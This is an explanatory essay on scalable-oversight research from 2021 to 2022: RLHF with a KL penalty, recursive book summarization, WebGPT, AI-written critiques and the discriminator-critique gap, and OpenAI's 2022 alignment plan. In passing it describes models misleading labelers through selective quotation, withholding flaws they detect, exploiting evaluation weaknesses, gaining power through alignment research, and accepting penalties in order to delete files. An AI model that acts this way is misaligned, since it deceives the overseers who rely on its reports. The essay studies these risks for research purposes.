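Because the starting model already writes well, training can also make it worse. Both 2021 experiments therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning. If $x$ is the text to summarize and $y$ the summary, the model in training receives

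$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model now writes $y$, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model writes it. Wu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02 for most runs. Suppose training has doubled the probability of each token in a 128-token summary. The logarithm is then $128 \times 0.69 \approx 89$, and the penalty is about 1.8 points. To offset it, the summary must score about 1.8 points higher than one with no penalty, a lead at which the preference formula predicts that labelers would choose it about 86% of the time. A game-playing agent that starts from random behavior has no $\pi_0$ worth staying close to. For a language model, the penalty limits how far training can shift the model toward texts that the reward model overrates.

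The change only partly followed the 2018 paper's recommendations. Leike and colleagues had argued for making natural language central to the agent's design and training. They expected people to give feedback in their own words, and expected this to be more efficient than rigid ratings. In the book experiment, labelers highlighted mistakes and wrote notes, but briefly trying to train the reward models on the highlighted mistakes did not improve them. The reward models still learned from people's choices between two texts.

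DeepMind had also hoped in 2018 that language would make reward models easier to understand, but the reward models of 2021 still produced a single number without an explanation. The 2018 paper described written instructions as a separate channel that would be harder to fake than anything in the agent's surroundings. WebGPT lacked this protection because it received the user's question and the text of the current web page in the same prompt.

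### Summarizing books

In *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), OpenAI described the book experiment as a test of scalable alignment techniques. Labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarize it. The task resembles the fantasy novel task in the 2018 paper in this respect. It also offered a way around Leike's difficulty from 2019. People could not judge book summaries directly at a reasonable cost, but OpenAI could pay them to read the books for a small final test.

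The model could not process a whole book at once either, because GPT-3 takes in at most 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words. A fixed program first cuts the book into sections. The model summarizes each section, then summarizes groups of those summaries, and repeats this until one summary remains. The Dynamically Typed newsletter article *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the figures for *Romeo and Juliet*.

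| Text | Number of pieces | Total words | Words per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| The play | 72 sections | 25,433 | 353 |
| Summaries of sections | 72 | 5,809 | 81 |
| Summaries of those summaries | 7 | 692 | 99 |
| Final summary | 1 | 116 | 116 |

The model writes 80 summaries in all, and the last is about 1/200 the length of the play. The books in the training data, mostly novels, average more than 100,000 words. A typical book has about 200 sections and 20 second-level summaries, with two further levels above them.

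At the lowest level, a labeler saw the text of one section and, for context, summaries of what came before. At the next level, the labeler saw about ten section summaries written by a model and chose between two summaries of them. At the top of the *Romeo and Juliet* tree, a labeler would read 692 words instead of the play.

Labelers judged each summary only against the text they were given. If a section summary wrongly said that Romeo kills Mercutio, a second-level summary would count as accurate if it repeated the mistake and wrong if it corrected it. Wu and colleagues recognized this problem and found it more appealing to have labelers judge every summary against the book itself, using the lower-level summaries to help and checking the original where those summaries seemed confused. They decided against this design because their models could not read enough text at once, and because it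 would have complicated both the software and the labelers' work.

Labelers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared summaries the model had written, and a reward model learned from their choices. For single sections, a comparison took about 1.8 minutes, including reading, and writing a summary took 6.5 minutes. Comparisons were faster partly because labelers usually compared three summaries of the same passage at once.

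The team began by training the model to summarize the first 10 to 13 sections of each book. When those summaries looked reasonable, the team added the second-level summary that combines them, and then trained on the whole tree of summaries.

The last stage was disappointing. A model trained only on the opening sections and the summary that combines them did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level, and slightly better on a test in which a separate program answers questions about a book using only the summaries. The final model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it.

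Wu and colleagues offered several possible reasons. They had hardly tuned the settings of the largest models because of the cost. Labelers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so their feedback probably became less reliable toward the top of the tree. None of this explained why more training had made the largest model worse, and they could not rule out a bug or chance. The experiment therefore provides reasonable evidence that one level of help is useful, but little evidence about human feedback at higher levels, since adding that feedback produced no measurable gain.

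The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's summary and those of several models from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, scores that labelers also gave to some human summaries. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones.

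Ratings for whole books were also much lower than ratings for any single step, because the final summary includes mistakes from every level below. Many summaries read like a list of events. Others went wrong because the model saw only one section at a time. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, the model reported a marriage proposal when a man asked for the heroine's hand, although the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wanted to dance. More training might fix that mistake, but some information can disappear even if every step works well. If a couple's love shows only in small details scattered over 30 chapters, each detail may be too minor for its section's summary, and the labeler at the top level won't know that the final summary missed a main theme of the book. The 2018 example of the novelist has the same weakness.

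A commenter on the Alignment Forum raised a different concern under *Summarizing books with human feedback recursive GPT 3*. The commenter argued that researchers who want to learn about overseeing AI should probably work with the longest texts a model can handle, but that interesting ways of splitting up a task would then need longer texts than GPT-3 could read. The commenter saw this as a general difficulty of practicing on systems that are still worse than people at most things. The criticism of the task is fair, since the sections were short partly because of the model's limits. It does not affect the measured saving in labor, since judging a whole book once would have taken more than 50 times as much labor as judging one step.

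Wu and colleagues wrote that their method can count as a form of recursive reward modeling "if we understand the purpose" of the lower summaries to be helping a person judge the higher ones. That condition matters because the lower summaries helped the labeler but were also the only text from which the model wrote the next summary. They also called the method a specific version of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. The new result they claimed was that the approach could realistically work on a large and difficult task.

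### Answers with quotations

WebGPT came closer to the agents Leike talked about in 2019, because it searches for pages and clicks on links. It learned to answer questions posted on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. At each step, the model receives the question, the visible part of a web page and a short record of its earlier actions. It replies with a command, such as to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. When it finishes browsing, it writes an answer from the passages it quoted.

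The quotations let labelers compare two answers without doing independent research, which often requires expertise even with a search engine. Labelers can instead check whether the quoted passages support each answer. When asked why people consider some words "bad", for example, WebGPT wrote that such words generally concern things people do not like to discuss in public, such as bathroom functions, and cited a passage from a Vermont Public Radio page. Nakano and colleagues reported that clear instructions are easier to write for this kind of check, so labelers agree more often. Readers can also follow the links themselves.

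The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and about 21,500 comparisons between answers. Its best model learned from the demonstrations without reinforcement learning. It wrote 64 answers to each question, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. Labelers preferred these answers to the same model's single answers 68% of the time. They preferred single answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning to that same baseline 58% of the time. Combining the two methods brought little further benefit.

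Labelers preferred the best WebGPT model's answers 56% of the time over those written by the people who had demonstrated the browser, counting a tie as half. The advantage is small, but a model that only imitated those people would probably not exceed 50%. In a second comparison, labelers preferred the model's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For this comparison, the researchers removed the quotations and citations from WebGPT's answers, since Reddit users seldom give any, and hired new labelers, who received much shorter instructions. They considered the 56% result more meaningful because both answers in that comparison had references that the labelers could check, whereas many Reddit questions receive only a few low-effort answers.

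Neither figure measures truth directly. Nakano and colleagues did not test how often WebGPT made up subtle details, because labelers found these hard to spot. On a separate set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. For example, when asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. It had learned from ordinary questions to rely on what it found online, and it sometimes quoted very unreliable sites when answering this set.

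The quotations also introduced a new way to mislead the labeler. WebGPT chooses which passages the labeler sees, and its training rewards whatever the labeler finds convincing, so it can do well by selecting favorable evidence even when most of the evidence points the other way. In the office move example, the planner would also decide which facts the person hears, and there would be no critic to mention the closed street. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of the problem in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions, and they expected it to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. They suggested a remedy based on debate, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim. They noted that this would be a simple case of recursive reward modeling, because the model would help people evaluate its own work.

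## Training a model to criticise answers, 2022

WebGPT had no critic to look for evidence against its answers, but OpenAI's next experiment added one. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques, short texts that each point out a flaw in an answer, and tested whether these helped labelers notice flaws. Jeffrey Wu was also a lead author, and Leike was a coauthor.

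### The summaries and the critiques

The task was to summarize one aspect of a text. Labelers read a short story, a Wikipedia article or a web page, wrote up to eight questions about it, and answered each in a paragraph or less. They usually included one question that the text did not answer. One story describes a quiet king who does every job himself, and its last words reveal that he is a character in the video game Minecraft. One answer to a question about the setting described a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention the video game.

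OpenAI collected the training data in three rounds. In the first, labelers wrote questions and answers. In the second, a model trained on these wrote new answers, and labelers rated them and listed their flaws, starting with the most important. They graded each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, and often rewrote the answer to fix the flaw. In the third, labelers read 8 to 16 model-written critiques of one answer and marked the ones that were valid and helpful.

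Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to answer questions, predict whether a labeler would find any flaw in an answer, write critiques, predict whether a labeler would call a critique helpful, and revise answers. They used one model so that the critic would be as capable as the model it criticized. It learned by imitating the labelers, without reinforcement learning, and its training data included about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgments of helpfulness.

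### What labelers found with help

In the main experiment, labelers wrote as many critiques of an answer as they could think of. Some worked alone. Others also saw up to eight critiques from the best model, starting with those it predicted to be most helpful, and could adopt any with a click.

Each question had three answers: one from the model and two from a labeler, who wrote an honest answer and a misleading one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other labelers judged each answer with and without help, which made six conditions per question, with a different labeler for each. The texts were longer than those used in training, so there was more for labelers to overlook.

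Labelers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. Most of the critiques they submitted came from the model, and they edited 15% of the ones they adopted. Seeing the critiques did not noticeably change how long they took, apart from about a minute for each additional flaw. In an earlier trial, labelers found an average of 0.74 flaws per answer alone, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case.

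Many of the additional flaws were minor, and the largest increase was in complaints that the summary had left something out. But labelers also found more major and critical flaws, and more factual errors.

The misleading answers provide better evidence, because the people who wrote them had recorded the flaw they planted. Labelers found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. Saunders and colleagues describe this as finding the flaw 50% more often, although the two figures imply about two thirds more often. Each percentage has a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point difference is about 2.5 times its own standard error and is unlikely to be chance.

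One of these answers concerned the duties of two government bodies in Azerbaijan. Its writer had taken an accurate sentence about the police service and ministry staff and replaced the police with judges. The labeler working alone complained that the answer omitted some duties, but didn't mention the judges. The labeler with help adopted a critique written by the model that identified the error.

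### Does a longer list of flaws improve the verdict?

Finding more flaws is useful for training only if the labeler's final judgment becomes more accurate. Labelers working alone found flaws in 54% of the model's answers and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With help, they found flaws in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. But nobody knew the correct ratings, so the experiment cannot show whether the lower average was more accurate. Reading eight criticisms might lower a person's opinion of even a good answer.

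To check for this, the labelers who wrote the misleading answers judged every critique that other labelers submitted. They accepted 73% of the critiques written without help and 71% of those written with it, so labelers did not become much less selective. The number of valid critiques per answer rose from 0.62 to 0.96. These figures imply that the number of invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, or roughly one additional invalid critique for every two additional valid ones.

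A labeler can also find the flaw and still give the wrong verdict. In one story, Israeli soldiers come to take the father of a girl named Yafa, but the misleading answer was that they came for her mother. A labeler adopted the model's correct critique, marked the error as critical, and then rated the answer 7 out of 7. The rating may have been a slip, but the case counts as a success in the 45% figure.

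Critiques may also fail to improve a reward model, which usually learns from comparisons between answers. If critiques lower a labeler's opinion of two answers equally, the labeler still picks the same one, and the reward model learns nothing new.

Saunders and colleagues had started with comparisons. They took the combined choices of five unassisted labelers as the correct answer and checked whether help brought a single labeler closer to it. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while the improvement from model-written critiques was small and could have been noise. Help made the comparisons faster, but they dropped this test because measuring accuracy needed far more labeling.

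A former colleague of the team discussed the omission in an Alignment Forum post with the same title as OpenAI's announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*. The colleague thought that the speed and accuracy of people's evaluations would in some sense be the clearest measure, and that the planted flaws were the best evidence in the paper. The colleague called the work probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI output in a realistic setting, but "not yet a convincing demonstration" that the approach is promising in practice. That seems fair, because the experiment shows that critiques draw people's attention to real flaws, but not how much they improve people's choices between answers.

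### Producing an answer, detecting a flaw and stating it

A critic can help only with flaws it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities of the same model: producing an answer (G, for generation), detecting that an answer is flawed (D, for discrimination) and stating the flaw (C, for critique). They measured all three by the quality of the resulting answers.

For G, the model writes one answer. For D, it writes two and picks the one it predicts is less likely to have a flaw. For C, it writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious flaw is selected.

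Suppose 60% of a model's answers are good and 40% are flawed. If it writes two answers independently, both are good 36% of the time and both are flawed 16% of the time. Choosing between them matters only in the remaining 48% of cases, where one is good and the other is flawed. Suppose also that relying on the model's own prediction leads to the good answer in 80% of these mixed pairs, and a person relying on its critiques picks the good answer in 70%.

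| Method of choosing | Right choice in mixed pairs | Good answers overall |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no choice (G) | same as a coin flip, 50% | 36% + 24% = 60% |
| The model's prediction of a flaw (D) | 80% | 36% + 38.4% = 74.4% |
| A person's verdict on the critiques (C) | 70% | 36% + 33.6% = 69.6% |

The gap between generation and discrimination is 14.4 points, and the gap between generation and critique is 9.6. The difference of 4.8 points is the discriminator-critique gap, $D - C$, which reflects cases where the model's prediction favors the right answer but its critiques do not lead the person to it. With Yafa's story, for instance, the model might predict a flaw in the answer about her mother, yet write only that the answer should mention her father's gloves, which the person would treat as a minor omission.

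This gap is the most important of the three for oversight. If it were zero, the model could explain to a person what is wrong with every answer it can identify as bad. But a positive gap can occur even when the model has not detected a specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggested that the model might instead recognize a labeler's writing style and predict flaws because that labeler's answers often have them.

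The gap can also be negative, because the method gives critiques an advantage. A person checks whether each critique is valid, but nobody checks the model's prediction.

### How the gaps changed with model size

Saunders and colleagues repeated the measurements on five models of increasing capability. Larger models wrote better answers, which are harder to criticize. The share of answers in which labelers found nothing wrong rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the best. Even so, larger models more often wrote helpful critiques of their own answers. The best model's critiques were still substantially less helpful than people's.

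Discrimination also improved, so the discriminator-critique gap did not close. On the summaries, the gap was positive and about the same for every model size. Showing the person eight critiques of each answer raised C, but not to the level of D.

Results were mixed on four artificial tasks for which a program could check every answer and critique. The gap was positive for a logic puzzle in which the model has to make every clause of a formula true, and negative for adding six-digit numbers and for a reading test. On most of these tasks the gap may have shrunk as models grew, but on the reading test the trend was the opposite. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gap depends on the task and that it was unclear whether anyone could close it in general. In its announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI called reducing the gap an important priority for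 its alignment research.

In a related test, the model had to tell honest answers from misleading ones. In one version, it predicted whether each answer had a flaw. In the other, it wrote several critiques of each answer and judged the answer by its own estimate of how helpful the best critique was. The second version improved with more critiques but never matched the first. Saunders and colleagues took this to suggest that a simple form of debate, with one answer and one critique, would work less well than ordinary RLHF on this task. They added that larger models or harder tasks might change the result.

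### How much of the 2018 scheme this was

The experiment closely resembles Leike's 2018 game, in which one agent proposes a plan and another names its largest weakness. The answer corresponds to the plan, and the critique to the naming of its weakness. The table compares the experiment with one full level of assistance in recursive reward modeling.

| Step in the 2018 scheme | What OpenAI did in 2022 |
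|---|---|
| People judge the assistant's work without help | Labelers marked the model's critiques as helpful or not |
| A reward model learns these judgments, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant | The model learned to predict the judgments, but only to rank critiques. It learned to write them by imitation |
| The assistant helps people judge the main agent's work | Labelers saw up to eight critiques of each answer |
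| A reward model learns the assisted judgments | Not done |
| Reinforcement learning trains the main agent on that reward model | Not done |

Saunders and colleagues did not train a model on the assisted judgments. They described the experiment as a preliminary check on two-step recursive reward modeling, since better judgments should provide a better training signal. They named training on those judgments as a possible next step, to be followed by critics that help people judge other critics. In *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI wrote that it was only "beginning the work" of adding critic models to its RLHF labeling.

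In the 2021 book experiment, OpenAI trained on assisted judgments, but the summaries that helped the labelers were also the model's source text. In the main 2022 experiment, OpenAI used the critic only to inform the labeler.

The missing steps could change the result, because a model that learns from assisted judgments is rewarded for answers whose flaws both the critic and the labeler miss. The 2022 model had not been trained to produce such answers. Saunders and colleagues did not know whether larger models would still be better at criticizing themselves if both the answers and the critiques were trained with reinforcement learning.

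### Leike's reading, and the missing coding tasks

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, from December 2022, Leike called the 50% increase surprisingly strong, because the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people. The result made him much more confident in recursive reward modeling, since helping people evaluate had turned out to be easier than he had thought. He suggested that this was either because OpenAI's labelers were not very careful or because models that are not very smart are still good at noticing random flaws.

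The first explanation would make the result less relevant to recursive reward modeling, which is meant for work that even careful people misjudge. According to OpenAI, evaluating one of these summaries takes a person about 10 minutes, so the task could not test whether critiques help with such work.

Leike also found the discriminator-critique gap surprisingly small. His team had since tried and failed to produce a clear example of it, both in toy tasks and with a set of code made for the purpose. He concluded that current models seemed quite good at reporting what was wrong with their own work. It still worried him that the gap did not shrink with model size. If the gap stays constant, making models larger won't by itself stop critics from leaving out flaws they detect, even as people come to depend more on them.

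In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published two months later, Leike (2023) described the benefit of critiques as still "a more subtle effect" and hoped for a stronger one. He thought planted flaws were the best way to measure progress. Researchers can take a real answer, make it worse in a known way, and test whether people find the flaw with and without an AI assistant's help. The researchers know what to look for even if the full answer is too hard for anyone to judge. A listener objected that the assistant might recognize signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself, and Leike agreed this was an open problem.

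Harder tasks were the obvious next step, and code was a natural choice because people often miss bugs but can confirm one that someone else points out. In its August 2022 plan, OpenAI said it was preparing a set of coding tasks that unassisted people would find very difficult to evaluate reliably. It hoped to release them soon, but does not appear to have done so. The code that Leike mentioned in December may have come from the same project, but he did not say. OpenAI later returned to critiques of code with CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) presented in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*.

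## The August 2022 plan: what it kept and what it dropped

OpenAI's plan of 24 August 2022 made AI assistance for human evaluators the second of three parts in its alignment strategy. Much of the method came from the 2018 DeepMind paper, but Leike and his new coauthors wanted to use it for a narrower purpose.

### The three parts

OpenAI wanted a training signal that would keep even very smart AI systems doing what people intend. It planned to apply known alignment methods to its most capable models, take those methods as far as possible, and record where they failed. The eventual target was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

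The first part was RLHF, which OpenAI already used for InstructGPT. People preferred InstructGPT to a pretrained model 100 times larger. Training it took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. InstructGPT still sometimes failed to follow simple instructions or made false statements, and some customers found it much less creative than the pretrained models. OpenAI considered it much easier to align than AGI, because people could supervise most of its tasks and it was not smarter than them. OpenAI did not expect RLHF alone to be enough to align AGI.

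The second part was assisted evaluation, OpenAI's response to the limits of RLHF. OpenAI wanted to use recursive reward modeling (RRM), debate and iterated amplification, and wrote that its "main direction is based on RRM". It described this as training models to help people evaluate its models on tasks too difficult to evaluate directly.

OpenAI gave four examples. Its book-summarizing model could write chapter summaries for a judge who had not read the book. WebGPT supplied quotations and links for checking facts, and the 2022 critic pointed out flaws in answers. The fourth was a set of coding tasks that OpenAI was still preparing, which would provide work that was hard to judge without helping anyone judge it.

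OpenAI was especially interested in assistants that help people tell correct solutions from misleading or deceptive ones. Its example was Move 37, the surprising Go move that Leike and colleagues had used in 2018 to make the same point. An unfamiliar solution may be brilliant or may only exploit a weakness in the evaluation, and a person who cannot tell which will either reject good ideas or reward cheating.

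In the third part of the plan, AI systems would do alignment research. OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought finding one would be very difficult. It therefore planned to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment research than people. People would spend less time producing research and more time reviewing it. OpenAI thought future versions of WebGPT, InstructGPT and the code-writing model Codex could be a starting point, though the existing versions were not capable enough.

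The third part depends on the second because OpenAI expected people to review this research with AI assistance. Suppose a model proposes a new way to train honest AI systems and submits code and experimental results. An AI assistant might point out that the experiment tested the trained system only on questions whose answers it had already seen. The reviewer can check this and reject the proposal, and the rejection can help train the model that proposed it.

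### Two posts from March 2022

Leike had outlined the second and third parts in two posts on his personal blog five months earlier. In one, he argued for recursive reward modeling as a way to extend RLHF to tasks that people find hard to evaluate. Under the heading "Reinforcement learning from human feedback won't scale", he wrote that RLHF could not directly train AI systems on such tasks, because people who cannot evaluate what a system is doing do not know whether it is following their intentions.

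The other post introduced the alignment MVP (minimal viable product), an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. According to the quotations in *Lessons from Jan Leike*, Leike thought such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts. He believed that a shortage of talented people was holding back alignment research, and that automation would let organizations turn computing power, and therefore money, into progress. He also found it much easier to recognize a promising alignment idea than to think of one.

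Leike had already connected the two proposals in March. He argued that RLHF and recursive reward modeling might be enough to align the MVP if people can recognize a good alignment proposal, perhaps with help from an AI they trust. The August plan kept this reasoning and added OpenAI's experiments as evidence that the work had begun.

### A smaller goal

In 2018 Leike and colleagues wanted a method that scales to superhuman agents, and wrote that anything less could only be a "stopgap". In December 2022 Leike accepted something close to a stopgap, writing in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that recursive reward modeling would not scale indefinitely and only had to scale far enough for people to supervise a lot of alignment research.

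He attributed the change to language models. Before their rise, he had thought of alignment as a search for a once-and-for-all solution. A language model starts with broad knowledge, and researchers can present much of their work to it as text or code, so it might become useful for alignment research while still worse than people at most other things.

A system that only has to do research is also easier to align. In the same post, Leike contrasted it with a general-purpose digital agent that acts in the world like a chief executive. The research system does not have to set its own goals, pursue them over long periods or remember everything it has done. It does not need an internet connection, and its developers could damage its knowledge of biology or other unrelated subjects as a precaution. It would not need training on long-term real-world results, such as whether a company was still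 profitable five years later.

Leike would even tolerate a discriminator-critique gap, where the model can detect flaws that it does not mention. If the model helps write ten alignment proposals and fails to mention a flaw in three of them, people can still use the other seven if they have another way to find the three bad ones. He added that people should mistrust the model's work anyway and discard whatever they cannot evaluate rigorously.

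The smaller goal brought new risks. OpenAI acknowledged that the least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if it was not properly aligned. OpenAI would then get little help from its own systems. Leike wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that automated alignment research needs especially close scrutiny, because that research would influence how people build the next generation of AI and could give a system a way to gain power.

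Leike also discussed the objection that most daily alignment work is ordinary machine learning, such as writing code, training models and looking at plots. A system that can do this work can also make AI more capable, perhaps faster than researchers can align it. Leike replied that others would automate machine learning research anyway. After automation, a laboratory could move computing power to alignment whenever its alignment methods fell short, which is easier than persuading people to change jobs. A reader commented that alignment might still lag behind capabilities until people could no longer control the system well. A laboratory could respond by moving computing power as Leike described, but it would have to be willing to give up some progress on capabilities.

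Both of the 2022 plan's most distinctive ideas have precedents in the 2018 paper. Leike and colleagues wrote then that they were aiming for a "minimal viable product", meaning a method good enough to align agents in practice. They noted that physics is good enough to send people to the moon, even though it has not unified gravity with the other forces. By 2022, the minimal viable product was an AI system that would help find better methods, so the initial method only had to align that system.

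The 2018 paper also mentions AI "research assistants" when it discusses training agents to imitate people. Leike and colleagues doubted that imitation could compete with other methods in the long run, since even a perfect imitator is only as good as the person it copies, but they thought it might produce assistants that help with other alignment work. In 2022 this minor use became the main goal, and OpenAI expected the assistants to eventually develop better alignment methods than people had. The 2018 paper's hypothetical agent that runs experiments and writes papers is a closer precedent, because people would train it by recursive reward modeling.

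### The two documents compared

The plan is a short blog post and the DeepMind paper is a long survey of a research direction, so OpenAI may have left out some of the paper's ideas without rejecting them.

| Item | 2018 paper | August 2022 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Judging is easier than doing | Assumed for many tasks | Asserted for alignment research, especially with assistance |
| Forms of help | Background information, summaries, interpretation of the agent's neural network, solutions to smaller problems | Chapter summaries, quotations and links, critiques |
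| Type of system | An agent that learns by reinforcement learning in an environment | A pretrained language model that learns from human feedback |
| Low cost | One of three requirements | Not a requirement, though InstructGPT's low cost counts in its favor |
| Side-constraints | A learned model blocks dangerous actions | Absent |
| Feedback on outcomes not yet reached | One of ten suggested approaches | Absent |
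| Formal verification | One of five ways to establish trust | Absent |
| Safety certificates | An ambitious goal | Absent |
| Interpretability | A way to establish trust, and a form of help | An area where OpenAI says it invests too little |

The 2022 plan used a narrower version of the assumption that judging is easier than doing, but depended on it more. If the assumption had failed for novels, people could still have used the 2018 proposal, recursive reward modeling, for other tasks. OpenAI needed it to hold for alignment research, because the third part of its plan depends on people being able to review that research.

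Interpreting the agent's neural network was the only form of help that would have shown people how a system reached its result. The others, such as chapter summaries, quotations and critiques, help people judge the finished work. OpenAI acknowledged that the plan underemphasized interpretability and robustness (reliable behavior in unusual or hostile conditions), and invited researchers in both areas to apply for jobs.

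In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Leike reconsidered the 2018 requirement of low cost. An alignment tax is any extra cost of making a system aligned. If an aligned model has to write two answers and pick the better one to match an unaligned model's single answer, its performance tax is 100%. Leike thought even a 10% tax might drive away too many customers in a competitive market. A system for alignment research does not compete in that market, so a much higher tax could be acceptable.

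In Leike's example, the computing for automated alignment research would cost 1% of what it costs to develop the next AI system, before any tax. A tax of 1,000% would add ten times that amount, bringing the total to 11% of the development cost. Leike thought that "a 10x or even 100x performance tax could be acceptable", but with the same starting figure, a 100-fold tax would bring the total to 101%, slightly more than the cost of the system itself. That seems affordable only if the research is much cheaper to begin with or a laboratory is willing to double its budget.

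Leike did not have the same tolerance for delays. Aligning GPT-3 had taken OpenAI about nine months, but by December 2022 the company could produce a fairly good model in three months by reusing data and code. The tools for assisted evaluation were still in development. Leike wrote in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that if alignment research could not keep up, people would have to slow or pause AI progress, which would be very difficult to coordinate.

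Several of the missing items concern what an agent might do before anyone can correct it. One is the side-constraint, which blocks an action outright. Leike and colleagues thought this could work better than a large penalty, because an agent may accept a penalty to get a larger reward later. If an agent loses 100 points for deleting a customer's files but a faulty reward model gives it 150 points afterward, it gains 50 points by deleting them. The closest idea in the 2022 plan is OpenAI's remark that AI systems do not need unrestricted internet access for alignment research.

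Ordinary feedback also comes after the agent has acted, which is too late when an assistant sends an email it shouldn't have. Leike and colleagues wanted people to give feedback on outcomes that had not yet happened. Software could generate videos of these outcomes, but the videos might omit important details or make no sense. The researchers thought descriptions in words might be more practical, since people also learn about bad outcomes from stories. An agent that plans ahead could then use the reward model to judge each imagined outcome and avoid the bad ones without trying them. Language models would have made such descriptions easier to produce, so the idea's absence from the August 2022 plan seems a real loss.

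Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property. By 2018, researchers had verified neural networks with over a million parameters, and Leike and colleagues thought it might soon be possible to verify practical reinforcement learning agents. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and this growth in model size is probably enough to explain why the plan does not mention verification. Leike returned to proofs for a different purpose in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, where he suggested that an AI system that proves theorems could safely help alignment researchers, because an ordinary program can check every proof.

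Leike and colleagues used "safety certificate" to mean evidence that would convince an outsider to trust a system, such as a score on a secret test held by a third party or a proof that a computer can check. OpenAI instead promised to share its alignment research when this was safe and to be open about how well its methods worked. This gives outsiders less protection, because OpenAI still decides what to test and what to publish.

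### Did OpenAI drop the recursion?

The August plan uses the word "recursive" only once, in the name "recursive reward modeling". It does not mention a sequence of agents, and each of its first three examples involves help at a single step. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had dropped the recursion.

That conclusion depends on what "recursion" means. If it means only the name of the 2018 method, OpenAI clearly kept it. It can also mean a training chain, in which people train each agent with help from the previous one. Or it can mean checking from the bottom up, in which people judge each piece of help before using it to judge the harder task. By August 2022, OpenAI had not built a full training chain, but it had practiced some bottom-up checking, which Leike later defended as a principle.

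The training chain is the most natural reading of "recursive reward modeling." *Notes on OpenAI's alignment plan*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of judging a philosophy essay. One model helps a person judge the essay by finding the paragraphs containing the argument's key steps. If people cannot easily train that model, another model helps them judge its work, and so on. The post lists a separate method, in which a general-purpose model helps people produce its own training data. WebGPT and the 2022 critic fit this second method better, since each supplied evidence about its own answers.

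The four examples differ in how far they meet each meaning.

| Example | Name | Training chain | Checking from the bottom up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book summaries | Accepted by the researchers, with a condition | Partly, with one model at every level | Partly |
| WebGPT | Used only for a proposed extension | No | Partly, at one level |
| Critiques | Described as a preliminary check | No | Yes, at one level |
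| Coding tasks | Only through their place in the plan | No | No assistant yet |

The book experiment comes closest to a training chain, because it trained the model further on labelers' assisted judgments. But the model's task was almost the same at every level, whereas in the 2018 scheme each assistant helps people judge a broader and harder task than its own.

Labelers also checked some section summaries directly against the text. But a labeler at a higher level relied on section summaries that nobody may have checked. The evidence that the model could summarize a section came from other sections, so the labeler had to assume that the model had done equally well on the unchecked ones.

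WebGPT's labelers read the quoted passages before judging an answer, so they checked the help they received, but not what the model had left out. With critiques, the labeler could compare a reported flaw with the source text and ignore it if it was wrong. This is checking from the bottom up, but only at one level.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike noted that some people consider recursive reward modeling a form of iterated amplification, in which the AI assistant provides the amplification and RLHF provides the distillation. The critique experiment included only the amplification, whereas a training chain has to repeat both steps.

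OpenAI did describe another kind of chain in the third part of the plan, where it expected AI systems to work with people to make "their own successors" more aligned. Leike later wrote that this would be the most urgent task for an automated alignment researcher. As in the 2018 scheme, each generation would help produce the next. But the help is broader, because an earlier system might invent a new training method as well as assist a judge. This makes it harder to say what a person must check before relying on that help.

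Leike defended checking from the bottom up in the same December post, while answering a concern about generalization. Researchers might train a model on tasks that people can judge and hope it behaves equally well on tasks they cannot. Leike thought this was risky even if it seemed to work, because without evaluating the harder tasks, people would be "flying blind" and might notice a failure far too late.

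A reward model already generalizes more safely, because people judge a random sample of the same tasks, and a serious problem is likely to appear in that sample. If 5% of all answers contain a flaw that people can recognize, a random sample of 100 will contain about five examples. If the flaw occurs only in hard answers, a sample of easy ones may contain none.

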